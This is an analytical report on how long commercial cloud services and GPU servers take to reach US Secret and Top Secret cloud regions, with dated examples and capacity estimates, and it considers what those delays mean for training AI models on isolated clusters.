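# How far classified cloud regions lag behind commercial clouds, and what that means for isolated AI training

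## What classified cloud regions are and how their lag is measured

A classified region is a group of cloud data centers, isolated from the internet, that the US government has approved for Secret or Top Secret data. Commercial cloud companies build and run these regions for the intelligence agencies, the military and their contractors, using copies of the technology they sell to everyone else. A database service, an AI chip or a language model that any company can rent today may reach these regions weeks or years later, or never. An item's lag is the time between its commercial release and its arrival in a classified region.

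Lag is mostly a problem for the agencies that have to wait, but it also matters for AI security. A developer that wants to protect a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) from theft could train it on an isolated cluster, a large group of accelerators with no connection to outside networks. Accelerators are chips, such as Nvidia's GPUs or Amazon's Trainium, that do the arithmetic AI models need. The developer would have to bring every new chip and software update into the cluster from outside. Cloud companies have been bringing hardware and software into isolated networks for US agencies since 2014, and have published dated announcements as they did so.

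### Regions, partitions and GovCloud

An Amazon Web Services (AWS) region is a physical location where the company clusters data centers. Each region contains several availability zones, separate groups of one or more data centers, so that a failure in one zone leaves the others running. Regions are grouped into partitions. AWS's *Partitions* describes a partition as a "hard boundary": each has its own identity system, credentials from one do not work in another, and tools that copy data between regions do not work across partitions. The ordinary commercial regions share one partition, GovCloud has another, and the Secret and Top Secret regions are in other, separate partitions. A service that AWS launches commercially therefore becomes available in a classified region only after AWS deploys it there separately.

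AWS GovCloud, which people often group with the classified regions, opened in 2011 for data that is sensitive but unclassified, such as technical files under export control. Only US citizens administer it, and AWS checks that each customer is a US entity. But its service addresses can be reached from the public internet, and every GovCloud account is tied to a standard AWS account for billing. AWS calls it "an isolated partition of AWS with internet access" and shows customers how to work across the boundary. In one of its examples, an application in GovCloud calls the email service in a standard region to send a customer a confirmation message, which no Secret or Top Secret region could do.

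The rules for Secret data forbid such links outright. According to Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)*, the provider must use dedicated infrastructure in a facility approved for classified work, and may connect it only to SIPRNet, the Pentagon's network for Secret information. Federal agencies can share machines if software keeps them apart, but any other customer must be on physically separate equipment. For its Top Secret cloud, AWS advertises "complete physical and network isolation" and round-the-clock support from US citizens with security clearances.

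### Impact Levels

The Pentagon sorts cloud services by Impact Level, a scale of how sensitive the data is and how much harm its loss would do. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs the military's networks, writes the rules. The levels map onto types of region fairly neatly, and AWS assigns its own regions along these lines:

| Type of region | Most sensitive data allowed | Impact Level | Connected to |
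|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial (US) | Unclassified, low sensitivity | 2 | Internet |
| GovCloud | Controlled but unclassified | 4 and 5 | Internet, with separate credentials |
| Secret | Secret | 6 | SIPRNet and other Secret networks |
| Top Secret | Top Secret | None in DISA's guide; "IL7" in informal use | Top Secret networks such as JWICS |

DISA's *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025) goes no higher than Impact Level 6 (IL6) and leaves missions above Secret to other policies. An earlier edition had a short section on cloud services beyond Level 6, but DISA removed it "to alleviate confusion and any potential inaccuracy," according to the *CC SRG v1r2 Revision History*. The War Department, as the Defense Department now calls itself, still used the term IL7 on May 1, 2026, when it announced agreements with eight companies to deploy AI on its "Impact Level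 6 (IL6) and Impact Level 7 (IL7) network environments." Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) describes IL7 as a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems. An announcement that mentions IL7 is therefore less informative than one that mentions IL6, because no public document defines what a provider must do to reach IL7.

DISA's guide also addresses lag indirectly, saying that the infrastructure of an IL6 service should be "an exact or close copy" of the provider's commercial offering. The industry calls this parity, meaning that a classified region offers what the commercial regions offer. Providers advertise parity, and Oracle describes its classified regions as identical to its full commercial ones. Microsoft's service counts show how far from parity a region can be at a given time. In December 2020, Microsoft's *The broadest range of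 cloud innovation across US Government data classifications* reported that 137 services in Azure Government, the company's unclassified government cloud, met the highest civilian security standard. Eight months later, Microsoft's Secret cloud had 73 services, and its new Top Secret cloud was launching with a little over 60.

### Who runs them, and since when

AWS came first, opening its Top Secret-East region in 2014. AWS calls it the first air-gapped (not connected to outside networks) commercial cloud accredited for classified work. The AWS Secret Region followed on November 20, 2017, according to *AWS Secret Region Debuts as a Cloud for U.S. Intelligence Community* (Kerner, 2017). A second Top Secret region, Top Secret-West, opened in 2021, according to AWS's *Amazon to launch second Secret Cloud Region in 2025*. It is more than 1,000 miles from the first, so that an agency can keep working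 if one site fails. The second Secret region, Secret-West, opened on October 22, 2025, according to AWS (2025), and the original Secret Region is now called Secret-East.

The Top Secret level had a commercial cloud three years before the Secret level did, though the rules might suggest the opposite order. The intelligence community was the early customer and bought both regions through a single contract, Commercial Cloud Services (C2S).

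Three other large providers run classified clouds. Microsoft has Azure Government Secret, with three regions, and Azure Government Top Secret. Oracle (2020) announced its National Security Regions, for both the Secret and Top Secret levels, on September 16, 2020. Google instead offers Google Distributed Cloud, a smaller version of its cloud that can run in Google's data centers or the customer's own and needs no link to the rest of Google's network. It is only loosely a region, but it does the same job and needs the same approvals.

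CoreWeave, a cloud company that specializes in accelerators, may join them. It plans to work with the defense contractor Leidos to run its AI cloud inside data centers accredited for classified work, according to a July report, *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* (Constantin, 2026). Until now, agencies have had to get accelerators through general-purpose clouds or buy their own.

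### Lag and the three arrival dates

The definition is a subtraction:

lag = arrival date − commercial date

The commercial date, the easier of the two to establish, is the day the product reaches general availability in its first commercial region. General availability means the provider has opened the product to all eligible customers. Specifying the first region matters because other commercial regions also wait for new products. AWS's general policy, in its guide to choosing a partition, is to bring services, features and machine types to all its regions within 12 months of general availability, subject to demand and other factors. A lag of some months in a classified region may therefore be no longer than the wait in a small commercial region.

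The arrival date is harder, because at least three different events go by that name.

**Installed.** The hardware or software is physically in the region and runs. Nobody may use it for classified work yet.

A cloud service is **authorized** when an official has formally accepted the security risk of putting classified data on it. This acceptance is called an authorization to operate. For cloud services, DISA issues the Pentagon's version, a provisional authorization. The authorization covers a specific offering rather than the company, so each new service must be added to the approval.

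**Open.** Ordinary users with the right clearance, network connection and contract can switch it on.

Microsoft's Top Secret cloud shows how far apart installation and authorization can be. In December 2020, Microsoft said it had recently finished building the regions and was working with the government on accreditation. Microsoft's *Azure Government Top Secret now generally available for US national security missions* announced authorization and general availability in August 2021. A lag measured only to installation would leave out the roughly eight months when the data centers were finished but not yet authorized.

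A cloud system can be authorized more than once because the intelligence agencies and the Pentagon approve systems separately. In April 2024, *Google Public Sector achieves Top Secret and Secret cloud authorization* (Palmer, 2024) announced that Google's isolated cloud could host Secret and Top Secret work for the intelligence community, but only Top Secret work for the Defense Department. *Google Distributed Cloud (GDC) & GDC air-gapped appliance* (Palmer, 2025) dates approval for the military's Secret data to May 28, 2025. The product had been on general sale since March 2023, according to SiliconANGLE (2024), so its lag at the Secret level was about 13 months for the intelligence community and 26 months for the Defense Department. Quoting either figure without specifying whose approval it refers to would be misleading.

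AWS's Secret Region had a milder version of the same split. It already had an IL6 authorization when it opened in 2017, and AWS reported that DISA soon added 11 services to that authorization. Two other batches, of 15 and 10 services, each followed an evaluation by members of the intelligence community. A service's date in either of those batches is the day the military could use it for production work, and intelligence users may have had it earlier.

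The longest lag on record is between a region's opening and its availability to all potential customers. ITPro's *AWS stores US spy agency data in Secret Region* reported in 2017 that government customers outside the intelligence community could use the region if they had access to a Secret-level network and their own contract. Defense contractors with their own classified work generally had to keep building private data centers until June 30, 2026, when AWS released a version for them, according to Intelligence Community News' *AWS launches Secret Cloud for Industry*. MeriTalk quoted an AWS executive telling a conference that these firms could now use the same Secret regions as the military "for the first time." At the release, the region was more than eight and a half years old, and Amazon (2026) offered the new service only in Secret-East.

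For most purposes, the "open" date is the one to use, because customers can't use an item before then. It is also the date providers tend to announce. But an "open" date needs to be listed with the customers it applies to, and where a source gives only an authorization date, the actual lag for a user may be longer.

### What the public record leaves out

Almost everything publicly known about these dates comes from the sellers. A typical notice from AWS (2025) announced that a firewall service had become generally available in the Secret Region on August 8, 2025, and described what the service does, but did not state its capacity. The launch notice for Secret-West likewise advertises "comprehensive compute and storage solutions" without giving a number of servers or chips. Capacity matters far more for accelerators than for a firewall, because only a region with tens of thousands of chips,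 rather than a few dozen, could train a large model, and the press release would read the same for either.

A worse problem is that companies announce when a product arrives but not when it is still missing, so averaging the announced arrivals understates the delay, possibly by a lot. Suppose a provider releases ten services on the same day. Within three years, six of them reach the Secret region, after 12 months on average, and the other four are still missing. The average from the announcements is 12 months. Counting the missing four at the 36 months they have already waited raises it to (6 × 12 + 4 × 36) ÷ 10 = 21.6 months, which is a minimum because those four are still waiting.

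The same effect can make recent items in the record look faster even if nothing has sped up. An AI model released in June 2026 can have an observed lag of at most six months by December 2026, because any longer lag would not have ended yet. A fair comparison would measure the share of all items released in a past year that had arrived after 12 months, then do the same for a later year.

Measuring the lag properly requires a full list of the services each region offers, but the public lists are partial. Google Cloud's *DoD compliance scope for Distributed Cloud air-gapped* lists the services that its IL6 authorization covers, and Microsoft and AWS also publish lists of authorized services. An authorized service is not necessarily available, however, and Microsoft refers customers to their account representative for availability in its Secret regions. AWS did the same for its Secret Region's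 service catalog after the 2017 launch.

The lack of an announcement, on the other hand, is weak evidence that a service is unavailable. Breaking Defense reported in May 2026 that the National Security Agency was using Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic that was not yet on public sale. The article did not say whether the agency was running it on a classified network. If it was, the lag was negative and no provider had announced it. A copy of AWS's public client code in the repository of Chromium, Google's open-source browser project, names four isolated partitions, two of them with no regions listed. The empty entries suggest that AWS plans, and perhaps builds, ahead of what it announces, though they don't prove that a data center exists. Official announcements don't always give dates either. The War Department's statement about its eight AI suppliers did not say when any of their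 models would be available.

An announced date is therefore best read as the latest date an item could have reached the users in question. A missing announcement shows only that no arrival has been made public.

GovCloud's record is much fuller than that of the classified regions, and it is useful as a comparison, but it can't fill the gaps in theirs. GovCloud has a separate partition, its own staff rules and its own security approvals, so delays there show what can happen without an air gap. However, engineers can reach GovCloud over the internet, and its approvals concern unclassified data, so knowing that a service took six months to reach GovCloud doesn't establish its classified lag.

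## How late cloud services arrive in classified regions

Amazon Bedrock is AWS's serving platform, which lets customers call AI models from Anthropic, Meta and other developers without running servers. AWS made it generally available on September 28, 2023 (AWS, 2023). It reached the Top Secret cloud in January 2025 (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock launches with Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, 2025) and Secret-East on November 22, 2025 (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock is now available*, 2025).

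Ordinary servers can take longer than that. Customers rent the M6id, a general-purpose machine with fast built-in disks, for jobs such as data logging. AWS released it commercially on May 26, 2022 (*Introducing Amazon EC2 M6id instances*, 2022) and added it to the Secret Region just over three years later, on June 19, 2025 (AWS, 2025).

AWS brought Secrets Manager, which stores passwords and access keys, to GovCloud on June 11, 2019 (AWS, 2019) and to the Secret Region almost four years later (AWS, 2023). That gap is the minimum delay, because the service may have gone on sale before it reached GovCloud.

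| Service | Classified region | Commercial release | Arrival | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bedrock | Top Secret | September 28, 2023 | January 2025 | 15 to 16 months | AWS launch notice; AWS blog |
| Bedrock | Secret-East | September 28, 2023 | November 22, 2025 | 26 months | AWS launch notice; AWS Secret notice |
| M6id servers | Secret | May 26, 2022 | June 19, 2025 | 37 months | AWS launch notice; AWS Secret notice |
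| Secrets Manager | Secret | By June 11, 2019 | April 26, 2023 | At least 46 months | AWS GovCloud notice; AWS Secret notice |

Four figures from one provider don't make a useful average, especially since AWS chose which arrivals to announce. But they do show that a classified region has no single lag, since the longest is about three times the shortest.

The M6id's 37-month delay measures how long customers waited for one model, not the age of the newest hardware in the region. On September 27, 2025, 100 days after the M6id arrived, AWS added two server types with Intel processors one generation newer, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 C7i-flex and M7i-flex instances are now available* (2025).

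Some of the longest waits were for fairly basic tools. AWS launched SageMaker, its toolkit for building and training machine-learning models, in the Secret Region on October 19, 2023, almost six years after the region opened. AWS (2024) added Organizations, which lets a customer manage many accounts from one place, seven years after the opening. AWS (2025) added Glue, a service for preparing data, in April 2025, and AWS (2025) added a firewall for web applications that July. These waits are counted from the region's opening, while the lags defined earlier are counted from commercial release, so the waits understate the lag for any service older than the region. Organizations and Glue both went on general sale in 2017, before the region opened later that year, so their lags exceed seven years.

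### Top Secret before Secret

A higher classification does not always mean a longer wait. Bedrock reached AWS's Top Secret cloud about ten months before it reached Secret-East. AWS first deployed its Marketplace, a catalog of other companies' software, for the intelligence community in 2016, when its only classified region was Top Secret. The Secret Region got the Marketplace more than seven years later, on January 30, 2024. The most likely reason for AWS's order is that the intelligence agencies were its first classified customers.

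Bedrock was also slow to reach some commercial regions, so not all of its lag is specific to classified ones. AWS's *Document history for the Amazon Bedrock User Guide* lists when the service reached many of the commercial regions. Stockholm got it on February 27, 2025, after the Top Secret cloud. Northern California got it on July 28, 2025, 22 months after the first release. Five more commercial regions, including Cape Town and Bahrain, followed on November 18, 2025, four days before Secret-East. Secret-East therefore got Bedrock 26 months after Northern Virginia but only four months after Northern California.

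AWS missed its general 12-month target for Bedrock in commercial regions as well as classified ones. Security clearances did not cause the delay in California, which is a commercial region.

The M6id doesn't fit this explanation. By April 2023, 11 months after release, it was available in Tokyo, Sydney, Frankfurt and one of the two GovCloud regions, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 C6id, M6id, R6id instances are now available in additional regions* (2023). The Secret Region got it more than two years after that. Secrets Manager reached the Secret Region nearly four years after GovCloud. In both cases, most of the wait came after AWS had dealt with a separate partition and a set of government security rules for GovCloud.

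### How much of the catalog arrives

Dates describe only the services that arrived. To see how many didn't, the best public evidence is the scope tables in which Microsoft and AWS list their authorized services by Impact Level. Microsoft has also given totals in its announcements, and together they make a rough history:

| Cloud | Date | Services at the Secret level | Services at a lower level |
|---|---|---|---|
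| Azure Secret | At its IL6 authorization | More than 35 | 101 (highest civilian standard) |
| Azure Secret | August 2021 | 73 | Not stated |
| Azure Secret | June 2022 | More than 60 authorized at IL6 | Not stated |
| Azure Secret | November 2023 | 66 authorized at IL6 | 148 authorized at IL5 |
| AWS Secret | Current table | 79 authorized at IL6 | 148 authorized at IL5 |

The first row comes from Microsoft's *Accelerate classified missions*, which described the company's "drive toward commercial parity" when its Secret cloud had roughly a third as many services as its unclassified government offering. Microsoft's Top Secret cloud launched with more than 60 services, many more than the Secret cloud had at its IL6 authorization, perhaps because Microsoft had already adapted many of the same services to one isolated network.

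The fall from 73 to "more than 60" probably reflects a change in what Microsoft counted. In August 2021 it counted services in the Secret cloud, but in June 2022 it counted only those that DISA had authorized at IL6 (Microsoft, 2022). Intelligence agencies can approve services that DISA has not, so the later count may have left some out.

The last two rows are counts of entries in the scope tables. In Microsoft's table of November 2023, about 45% of the Azure entries with IL5 approval also had IL6 approval. In AWS's *DoD CC SRG*, the equivalent figure is a little over half. Both tables have 148 entries at IL5. Entries don't correspond exactly to services, because AWS, for example, lists each type of database separately. The AWS table also omits commercial services with no Pentagon authorization, so the Secret Region's share of the full commercial catalog must be lower. Microsoft updated its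 table in October 2025, and the Azure count may have risen since 2023. Microsoft gives authorization details for its Top Secret cloud only through its account representatives.

Which services are missing matters more than the percentage. Both Secret clouds have servers, storage, networking, the main databases and the software for running applications in containers. Most of the missing services are built on top of these. AWS has IL5 but not IL6 approval for its services that recognize images, transcribe speech, translate text and read scanned documents. In November 2023, Azure's image recognition, speech and translation services also had IL5 but not IL6 approval, as did its machine-learning workbench. These gaps would matter less to a team that can build its own tools on plain servers than to an agency that wants to buy them ready-made. Other missing services, such as AWS's services for hospital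 records, matter little.

The AWS table also suggests that most of the missing services are missing because AWS hasn't submitted them to DISA for review. The table lists 72 entries with IL5 approval but no IL6 approval, and it shows an IL6 review in progress for only three of them. DISA is reviewing a video-streaming service and a tool that tests how systems cope with failures, and an outside assessor is examining Kiro, AWS's AI coding tool. The other 69 are blank, though AWS may have early work under way that the table doesn't cover.

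Ranking Google and Oracle on the same scale would be misleading. Google may never have meant to include some of the services missing from the IL6 list of its smaller, isolated cloud, so the fair comparison is with the unclassified version of the same product. Testing Oracle's claim of identical regions would require comparing the lists of services available in an Oracle Secret region and in its commercial cloud on the same day, because regions with the same design can still run different services.

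### Services that arrive without all their features

When Bedrock opened in the Top Secret cloud, it included the web console, a "playground" for trying out models, and Guardrails, which filters model inputs and outputs. It lacked Knowledge Bases and Agents, which AWS said it planned to add in future releases.

Both omissions were substantial. Knowledge Bases lets a model look up relevant passages in a customer's own documents before it answers. Searching a large store of classified reports is an obvious reason for an intelligence agency to want a language model, and AWS promoted document search as a use of Bedrock in the same announcement. Customers could build the search themselves, because AWS did supply a model that converts text into searchable lists of numbers, but they would have to do work that Bedrock automated for commercial customers.

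Bedrock's Agents feature lets a model carry out a task in several steps by calling other software. AWS launched it commercially in November 2023, about 14 months before Bedrock opened in the Top Secret cloud without it. The lag for Agents was therefore still growing after Bedrock itself had arrived.

A service that reaches a classified region late may be close to retirement when it arrives. On July 30, 2026, AWS closed Agents to new commercial customers and pointed them to a newer product, AgentCore, which is authorized up to IL5 but not at IL6. When AWS opened Bedrock in Secret-East, it mentioned tools for deploying and operating agents without naming either product. A Secret customer who did get Agents may have built on a product AWS was about to retire, with no authorized replacement.

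Features lag behind their services in GovCloud too, though by less. Bedrock's prompt routing, which sends each request to a suitable model, became generally available on April 22, 2025, and reached GovCloud a little over two months later, on July 3. Bedrock's data automation feature, which extracts information from documents and recordings, became generally available on March 3, 2025, and reached GovCloud almost six months later, in late August.

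Announcements are a poor guide to this kind of gap. When AWS launched SageMaker in the Secret Region, its announcement described a data-labeling feature that can use outside vendors. That is normal in a commercial region but hard to imagine in a Secret one, where everyone who handles the data needs a clearance. The passage reads like a general product description that nobody had adapted. Readers can safely conclude from such an announcement only that some version of the service is available.

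Commercial users can download a software update the day it comes out, but classified users have to wait for somebody to bring it into their region. An organization can therefore have the right tool in an isolated region but lack the improvements in its latest release. On January 18, 2024, AWS announced that version 3.8.0 of ParallelCluster, a tool for setting up groups of servers for large computing jobs, was available in the Secret Region.

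### Whether contracts require parity

The government could write a deadline into its contracts, for example requiring any new commercial service to be open in the Secret region within a year. The natural place for one is the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability (JWCC), the contract through which the Pentagon has bought cloud services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle since December 2022. In its plan for checking the quality of that work, the Department of Defense says the aim is to provide "commercial cloud services, across all security domains, classification, and impact levels." This specifies where the companies must offer services, but not how soon after commercial release.

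Any deadline would more likely be in the Department of Defense's *Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability Performance Work Statement*, which defines what a contractor has to deliver. Whether it includes one is unconfirmed, so this section can't quote a parity clause.

Bedrock went on sale nine months after the Pentagon awarded the JWCC contract and took another 26 months to reach Secret-East. If the contract sets a deadline shorter than 26 months for bringing new services to classified regions, that deadline either didn't cover Bedrock or wasn't met.

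A contractual deadline would also be hard to write. If the deadline applied only to installation, a provider could meet it before anyone was able to use the service. If it applied to the day the service opened, the provider would be liable for delays caused by the government. Requiring full parity with the commercial cloud would oblige companies to rebuild services that no classified customer had asked for.

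The providers' public commitments are looser. Microsoft said in 2021 that it was adding services to its Secret cloud according to "mission priorities," and AWS's 12-month policy depends on demand. A service can therefore arrive fairly soon if an important customer wants it, but may never arrive if nobody asks for it.

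## How late accelerators arrive and how much capacity there is

Accelerators have reached classified regions sooner than many ordinary services. In the three best-documented cases, the lag was 11 to 14 months, compared with 26 months for Bedrock in Secret-East and 37 months for the M6id.

The P5, a server built around Nvidia's H100 GPU, matters most for AI training. AWS (2023) presented it as its fastest machine for deep learning when it went on general sale on July 26, 2023. AWS (2024) announced its availability in the Secret cloud on August 15, 2024, just under 13 months later.

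The G6 reached the Secret Region just under 11 months after its commercial release. It went on general sale on April 4, 2024, according to AWS's *Announcing general availability of Amazon EC2 G6 instances* (2024), and AWS (2025) announced it in the Secret Region on February 26, 2025. It is a much smaller machine, with 24 gigabytes of memory on each of its L4 GPUs. AWS suggests using it for translation, image analysis, speech recognition and graphics. An agency might find all of those useful, but nobody would choose the G6 to train a frontier model.

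Microsoft released servers with Nvidia's H200, a version of the H100 with more memory, on October 2, 2024 (Microsoft, 2024). They reached both Azure's Secret and Top Secret clouds 14 months later, according to Microsoft's *Unlocking New Possibilities* (2025). Microsoft described them as available and newly authorized, so customers could probably use them for classified work from that date.

| Server and GPU | Region | Commercial release | Arrival | Lag | Newest Nvidia GPU at AWS on arrival |
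|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P5, H100 | AWS Secret | July 26, 2023 | August 15, 2024 | Just under 13 months | H100 |
| G6, L4 | AWS Secret | April 4, 2024 | February 26, 2025 | Just under 11 months | H200 |
| ND H200 v5, H200 | Azure Secret and Top Secret | October 2, 2024 | December 4, 2025 | 14 months | B300 |
| P6-B200, B200 | GovCloud-West (unclassified) | May 15, 2025 | May 6, 2026 | Just under 12 months | B300 |
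| P6-B300, B300 | GovCloud-East (unclassified) | November 18, 2025 | April 14, 2026 | Just under 5 months | B300 |

An older case suggests that the lag can be longer than 11 to 14 months. The G5, the G6's predecessor, reached the Secret Region on October 5, 2023, according to AWS's notices for that month (*Introducing Amazon SageMaker*, 2023). It seems to have gone on sale commercially in late 2021, which would make its lag almost two years. Commercial customers had by then been renting H100s for ten weeks.

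AWS does not appear to have announced a newer GPU in its Secret or Top Secret regions since the G6. If none has arrived, by December 5, 2026, those regions were almost 27 months behind AWS's commercial regions on the H200 and almost 19 months behind on its successor, the B200. Both lags would be well above the 11 to 14 months for announced arrivals. But AWS may have installed newer chips without announcing them, and it would be surprising if its intelligence customers had gone two years without asking for any.

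### Months late and generations late

How outdated a chip is on arrival depends on what else has come out during the wait. When the P5 opened in the Secret cloud, 13 months behind the commercial cloud, its H100 was still the newest Nvidia GPU that AWS offered commercial customers. The H200 followed 25 days later, on September 9, 2024, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 P5e instances are generally available via EC2 Capacity Blocks* (2024).

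Microsoft's H200 servers took only about a month longer to arrive than the P5, but by then they were a full generation behind. AWS had been selling the B200, from Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, since May 15, 2025, and claimed up to twice the performance of its own H200 server (AWS, *Amazon EC2 P6-B200 instances powered by NVIDIA B200 GPUs now generally available*, 2025). It began selling the improved B300 on November 18 (AWS, *Amazon EC2 P6-B300 instances with NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra GPUs are now available*, 2025) and released a still larger system, the GB300, two days before Microsoft's announcement (AWS, *Amazon EC2 P6e-GB300 UltraServers accelerated by NVIDIA GB300 NVL72*, 2025).

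AWS has also been releasing new chips at shorter intervals. The H200 came out 13 and a half months after the H100, the B200 eight months after that, and the B300 another six months later. A region always 13 months behind would have received the H100 while it was still the newest, but would have received the B200 in June 2026, seven months after the B300 went on sale.

This somewhat overstates the problem, because the H200 and B300 are upgrades within a generation. According to Microsoft, the H200 has 76% more memory than the H100 and 43% more memory bandwidth, the rate at which the chip can read that memory. That helps, but it is a smaller step than a new design. AWS took almost 22 months to get from the H100 to the B200, the next full generation. A region 13 months behind would have had the current generation for about nine of those months and the previous one for the other 13.

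### How long other regions wait

GovCloud has no air gap, so its GPU dates help show how much of the delay comes from isolation. Servers with Nvidia's V100 reached GovCloud on September 19, 2019, about nine months after their introduction (AWS, 2019). The P6-B200 reached GovCloud-West on May 6, 2026 (AWS, 2026), just under 12 months after release. The P5 took about as long to reach the Secret cloud.

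The B300 arrived much faster. It was in GovCloud-East by April 14, 2026, less than five months after release, according to *Amazon EC2 P6-B300 instances are now available in the AWS GovCloud (US-East)* (2026), a repost of AWS's notice. Oregon was the only other AWS region that had it then. Northern Virginia, a commercial region on the east coast, got it three weeks later, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 P6-B300 instances are now available in the US East* (2026).

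The B200 reached GovCloud-West 12 months after its release, but most commercial regions didn't have it yet. AWS listed only three other regions that did: Oregon, Northern Virginia and Ohio. None was outside the United States, so GovCloud-West was among the first regions to get it.

The G6 allows the same comparison for a classified region. Zurich, Stockholm, Mumbai, Sydney and São Paulo got it on October 15, 2024, more than six months after release, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 G6 instances now available in additional regions* (2024). The Secret Region got it a little over four months after those regions. Several large commercial regions therefore shared more than half of the Secret Region's wait.

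Waiting is worse in a classified region, though, because its customers have no alternative. A company in Stockholm that needed a G6 in the summer of 2024 could rent one in another region over the internet, provided its data could leave Sweden, but an analyst with Secret data could not. Most commercial customers can therefore use a new accelerator once it is released anywhere, while classified customers must wait until it reaches their own region.

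### Availability and capacity

AWS did not say how many P5 servers the Secret cloud had. It did describe the fast network that links P5 servers so that many of them can train one model together. Nvidia said a single application on AWS's commercial cloud could use as many as 20,000 H100s connected this way, but AWS published no such figure for the Secret cloud.

Microsoft said that deployments of its H200 servers start with eight GPUs and "can scale up to thousands of GPUs." That describes what the design allows, and Microsoft did not say that either classified cloud held thousands. Microsoft did say it was expanding GPU capacity in both, which suggests that customers wanted more than was available.

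AWS has been more specific about GovCloud. Since June 12, 2026, customers there have been able to reserve GPU servers through a service called Capacity Blocks. According to AWS (2026), they can book up to eight weeks ahead, for as long as six months, in groups of one to 64 servers. With eight GPUs in each server, the largest group has

64 × 8 = 512 GPUs,

or about 2.6% of the 20,000 that Nvidia mentioned for one commercial application in 2023. AWS recommends the service for short training runs, for adapting existing models and for surges in use. The limit applies to one way of buying, and a large agency could presumably negotiate for more. Still, AWS advertises "assured access" as a benefit, and customers would hardly need that if they could always get a GPU server on request.

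Commercial customers face shortages too. AWS first sold H200 servers only through Capacity Blocks, and it tells customers who want the GB300 to contact a sales representative. In December 2026, Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic bring Claude on-premises via AI Factories* described dedicated AI computing capacity as "constrained due to surging demand."

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, gave a similar warning at a conference on September 22, 2026. "We don't have the capacity," he said, adding, "It's not just us; it's industry writ large" (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*).

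Stanley's warning applied to more than classified networks. He was worried that AI was "getting put into everything," and he wanted the department to choose models no larger than each job needs, to reduce the cost of running them. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's main AI platform, had 1.7 million users at the time, about half a million of them heavy users. His warning is good evidence of a general shortage of computing power for running models, but weak evidence about how many chips any Secret region has or whether they could train a model.

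Demand in the classified regions is likely to grow, however. At the same conference, James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, said the department would extend frontier models from its unclassified network to its Secret and Top Secret networks, and to programs with even tighter access. If a small part of GenAI.mil's use moves to those networks, it will compete for chips in the classified regions, which can't borrow capacity from elsewhere.

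Constantin, reporting on CoreWeave and Leidos, disagrees about the cause, writing that "the constraint is not chips but clearance." That fits CoreWeave, which already rents GPUs to the largest AI developers but has no approved facility where it can run them for intelligence agencies. Leidos is to supply what CoreWeave lacks, including accreditation, a secure design and cyber operations. Stanley and Constantin could both be right, because chips are scarce everywhere, and an agency that finds some still can't use them for classified work until they are inside an approved facility.

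### Planned capacity

The largest announced project is Amazon's. In November 2025, the company said it would invest up to $50 billion in AI and supercomputing for government customers, adding nearly 1.3 gigawatts of capacity across its Top Secret, Secret and GovCloud regions (Hill, 2025). Amazon planned to break ground in 2026 but gave no completion date.

Amazon did not say how much of the 1.3 gigawatts each type of region would get. AWS has two regions at each of the three levels, so an even split would give each region a little over 0.2 gigawatts. The split is unlikely to be even, and because the total includes GovCloud, the classified regions could get far less than 1.3 gigawatts. The new data centers will also serve ordinary government work such as satellite image analysis, scientific simulation and healthcare research.

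The investment covers Nvidia hardware and Amazon's Trainium chips. It is unclear whether any classified region already has Trainium. Amazon promised agencies "expanded access" to a list of products that includes Trainium, which might mean that some agencies already have it, perhaps only in GovCloud.

A later announcement is more useful because it specifies how many chips are for classified work. On August 26, 2026, AWS and Nvidia said they would build "AI factories," their name for data centers dedicated to AI, for the US government. According to Amazon, these will include 100,000 GPUs for workloads at IL6 and above.

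The same announcement covered 2 million Nvidia GPUs across all of AWS in 2027 and 2028, on top of more than a million that AWS had already planned to add starting in 2026. The government's 100,000 equal 5% of the 2 million. Edwards (2026) reports in *AWS, NVIDIA to Deploy 2M GPUs, Build Federal AI Factories* that the 2 million will be Blackwell Ultra chips, the generation of the B300, and two successors, Rubin and Rubin Ultra. If the government's GPUs come from the same deliveries, classified customers could get new chips much sooner after release than they got the H100 or H200. Amazon has not said which chips they will get, or when.

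These two plans may overlap, so adding them together would risk counting the same chips twice. A rough conversion shows how they compare. Suppose each GPU needs 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server, networking and cooling. Then the classified GPUs would need

100,000 × 2 kW = 200,000 kW = 0.2 gigawatts,

or about 15% of the power in the $50 billion plan. The 2 kilowatts are an assumption, and Rubin chips may well draw more.

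Amazon's whole program, which covers three levels of government data, is about the size of one campus for training frontier models as planned in 2025. The developer Crusoe said that year that the campus it was building in Abilene, Texas, which OpenAI uses, would reach 1.2 gigawatts. The 100,000 classified GPUs would need roughly a sixth of that campus's power.

That would still be a lot of computing power. It is five times as many GPUs as Nvidia said one application could use on AWS in 2023, and each chip would be considerably faster. If AWS put them all in one place and gave them to one customer, that customer could train a very capable model. But the plan is for multiple "factories" to run federal and national security workloads, and neither company has said that any will be large enough to train a frontier model.

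AWS also sells AI factories to other customers, and these look more like isolated training clusters than shared cloud regions do. The customer provides a building and power, and AWS installs and runs the accelerators, networking and cloud services for that customer alone. Amazon says the product operates "like a private AWS Region" and is built to run workloads at every classification level, including Secret and Top Secret. A facility would still need an authorization to operate before handling classified work, and approval for one customer's building would not automatically cover another's.

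The largest AI factory Amazon has described is in Saudi Arabia, where it is working with the AI company HUMAIN on a site with up to 150,000 AI chips, including GB300s. That is 50% more than AWS and Nvidia have promised for all US classified work. AWS can therefore plan a dedicated site this large when a customer has the money, space and electricity, though the Saudi site does not have to meet US rules for Secret data.

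In December 2026 AWS began offering Anthropic's Claude models inside AI factories. Amazon named Akbank, Forlex and Petrobras as interested organizations, none of them a US agency. The service runs finished models on the customer's premises, which takes far less hardware than training a frontier model.

### The computing roadmap in NSPM-11

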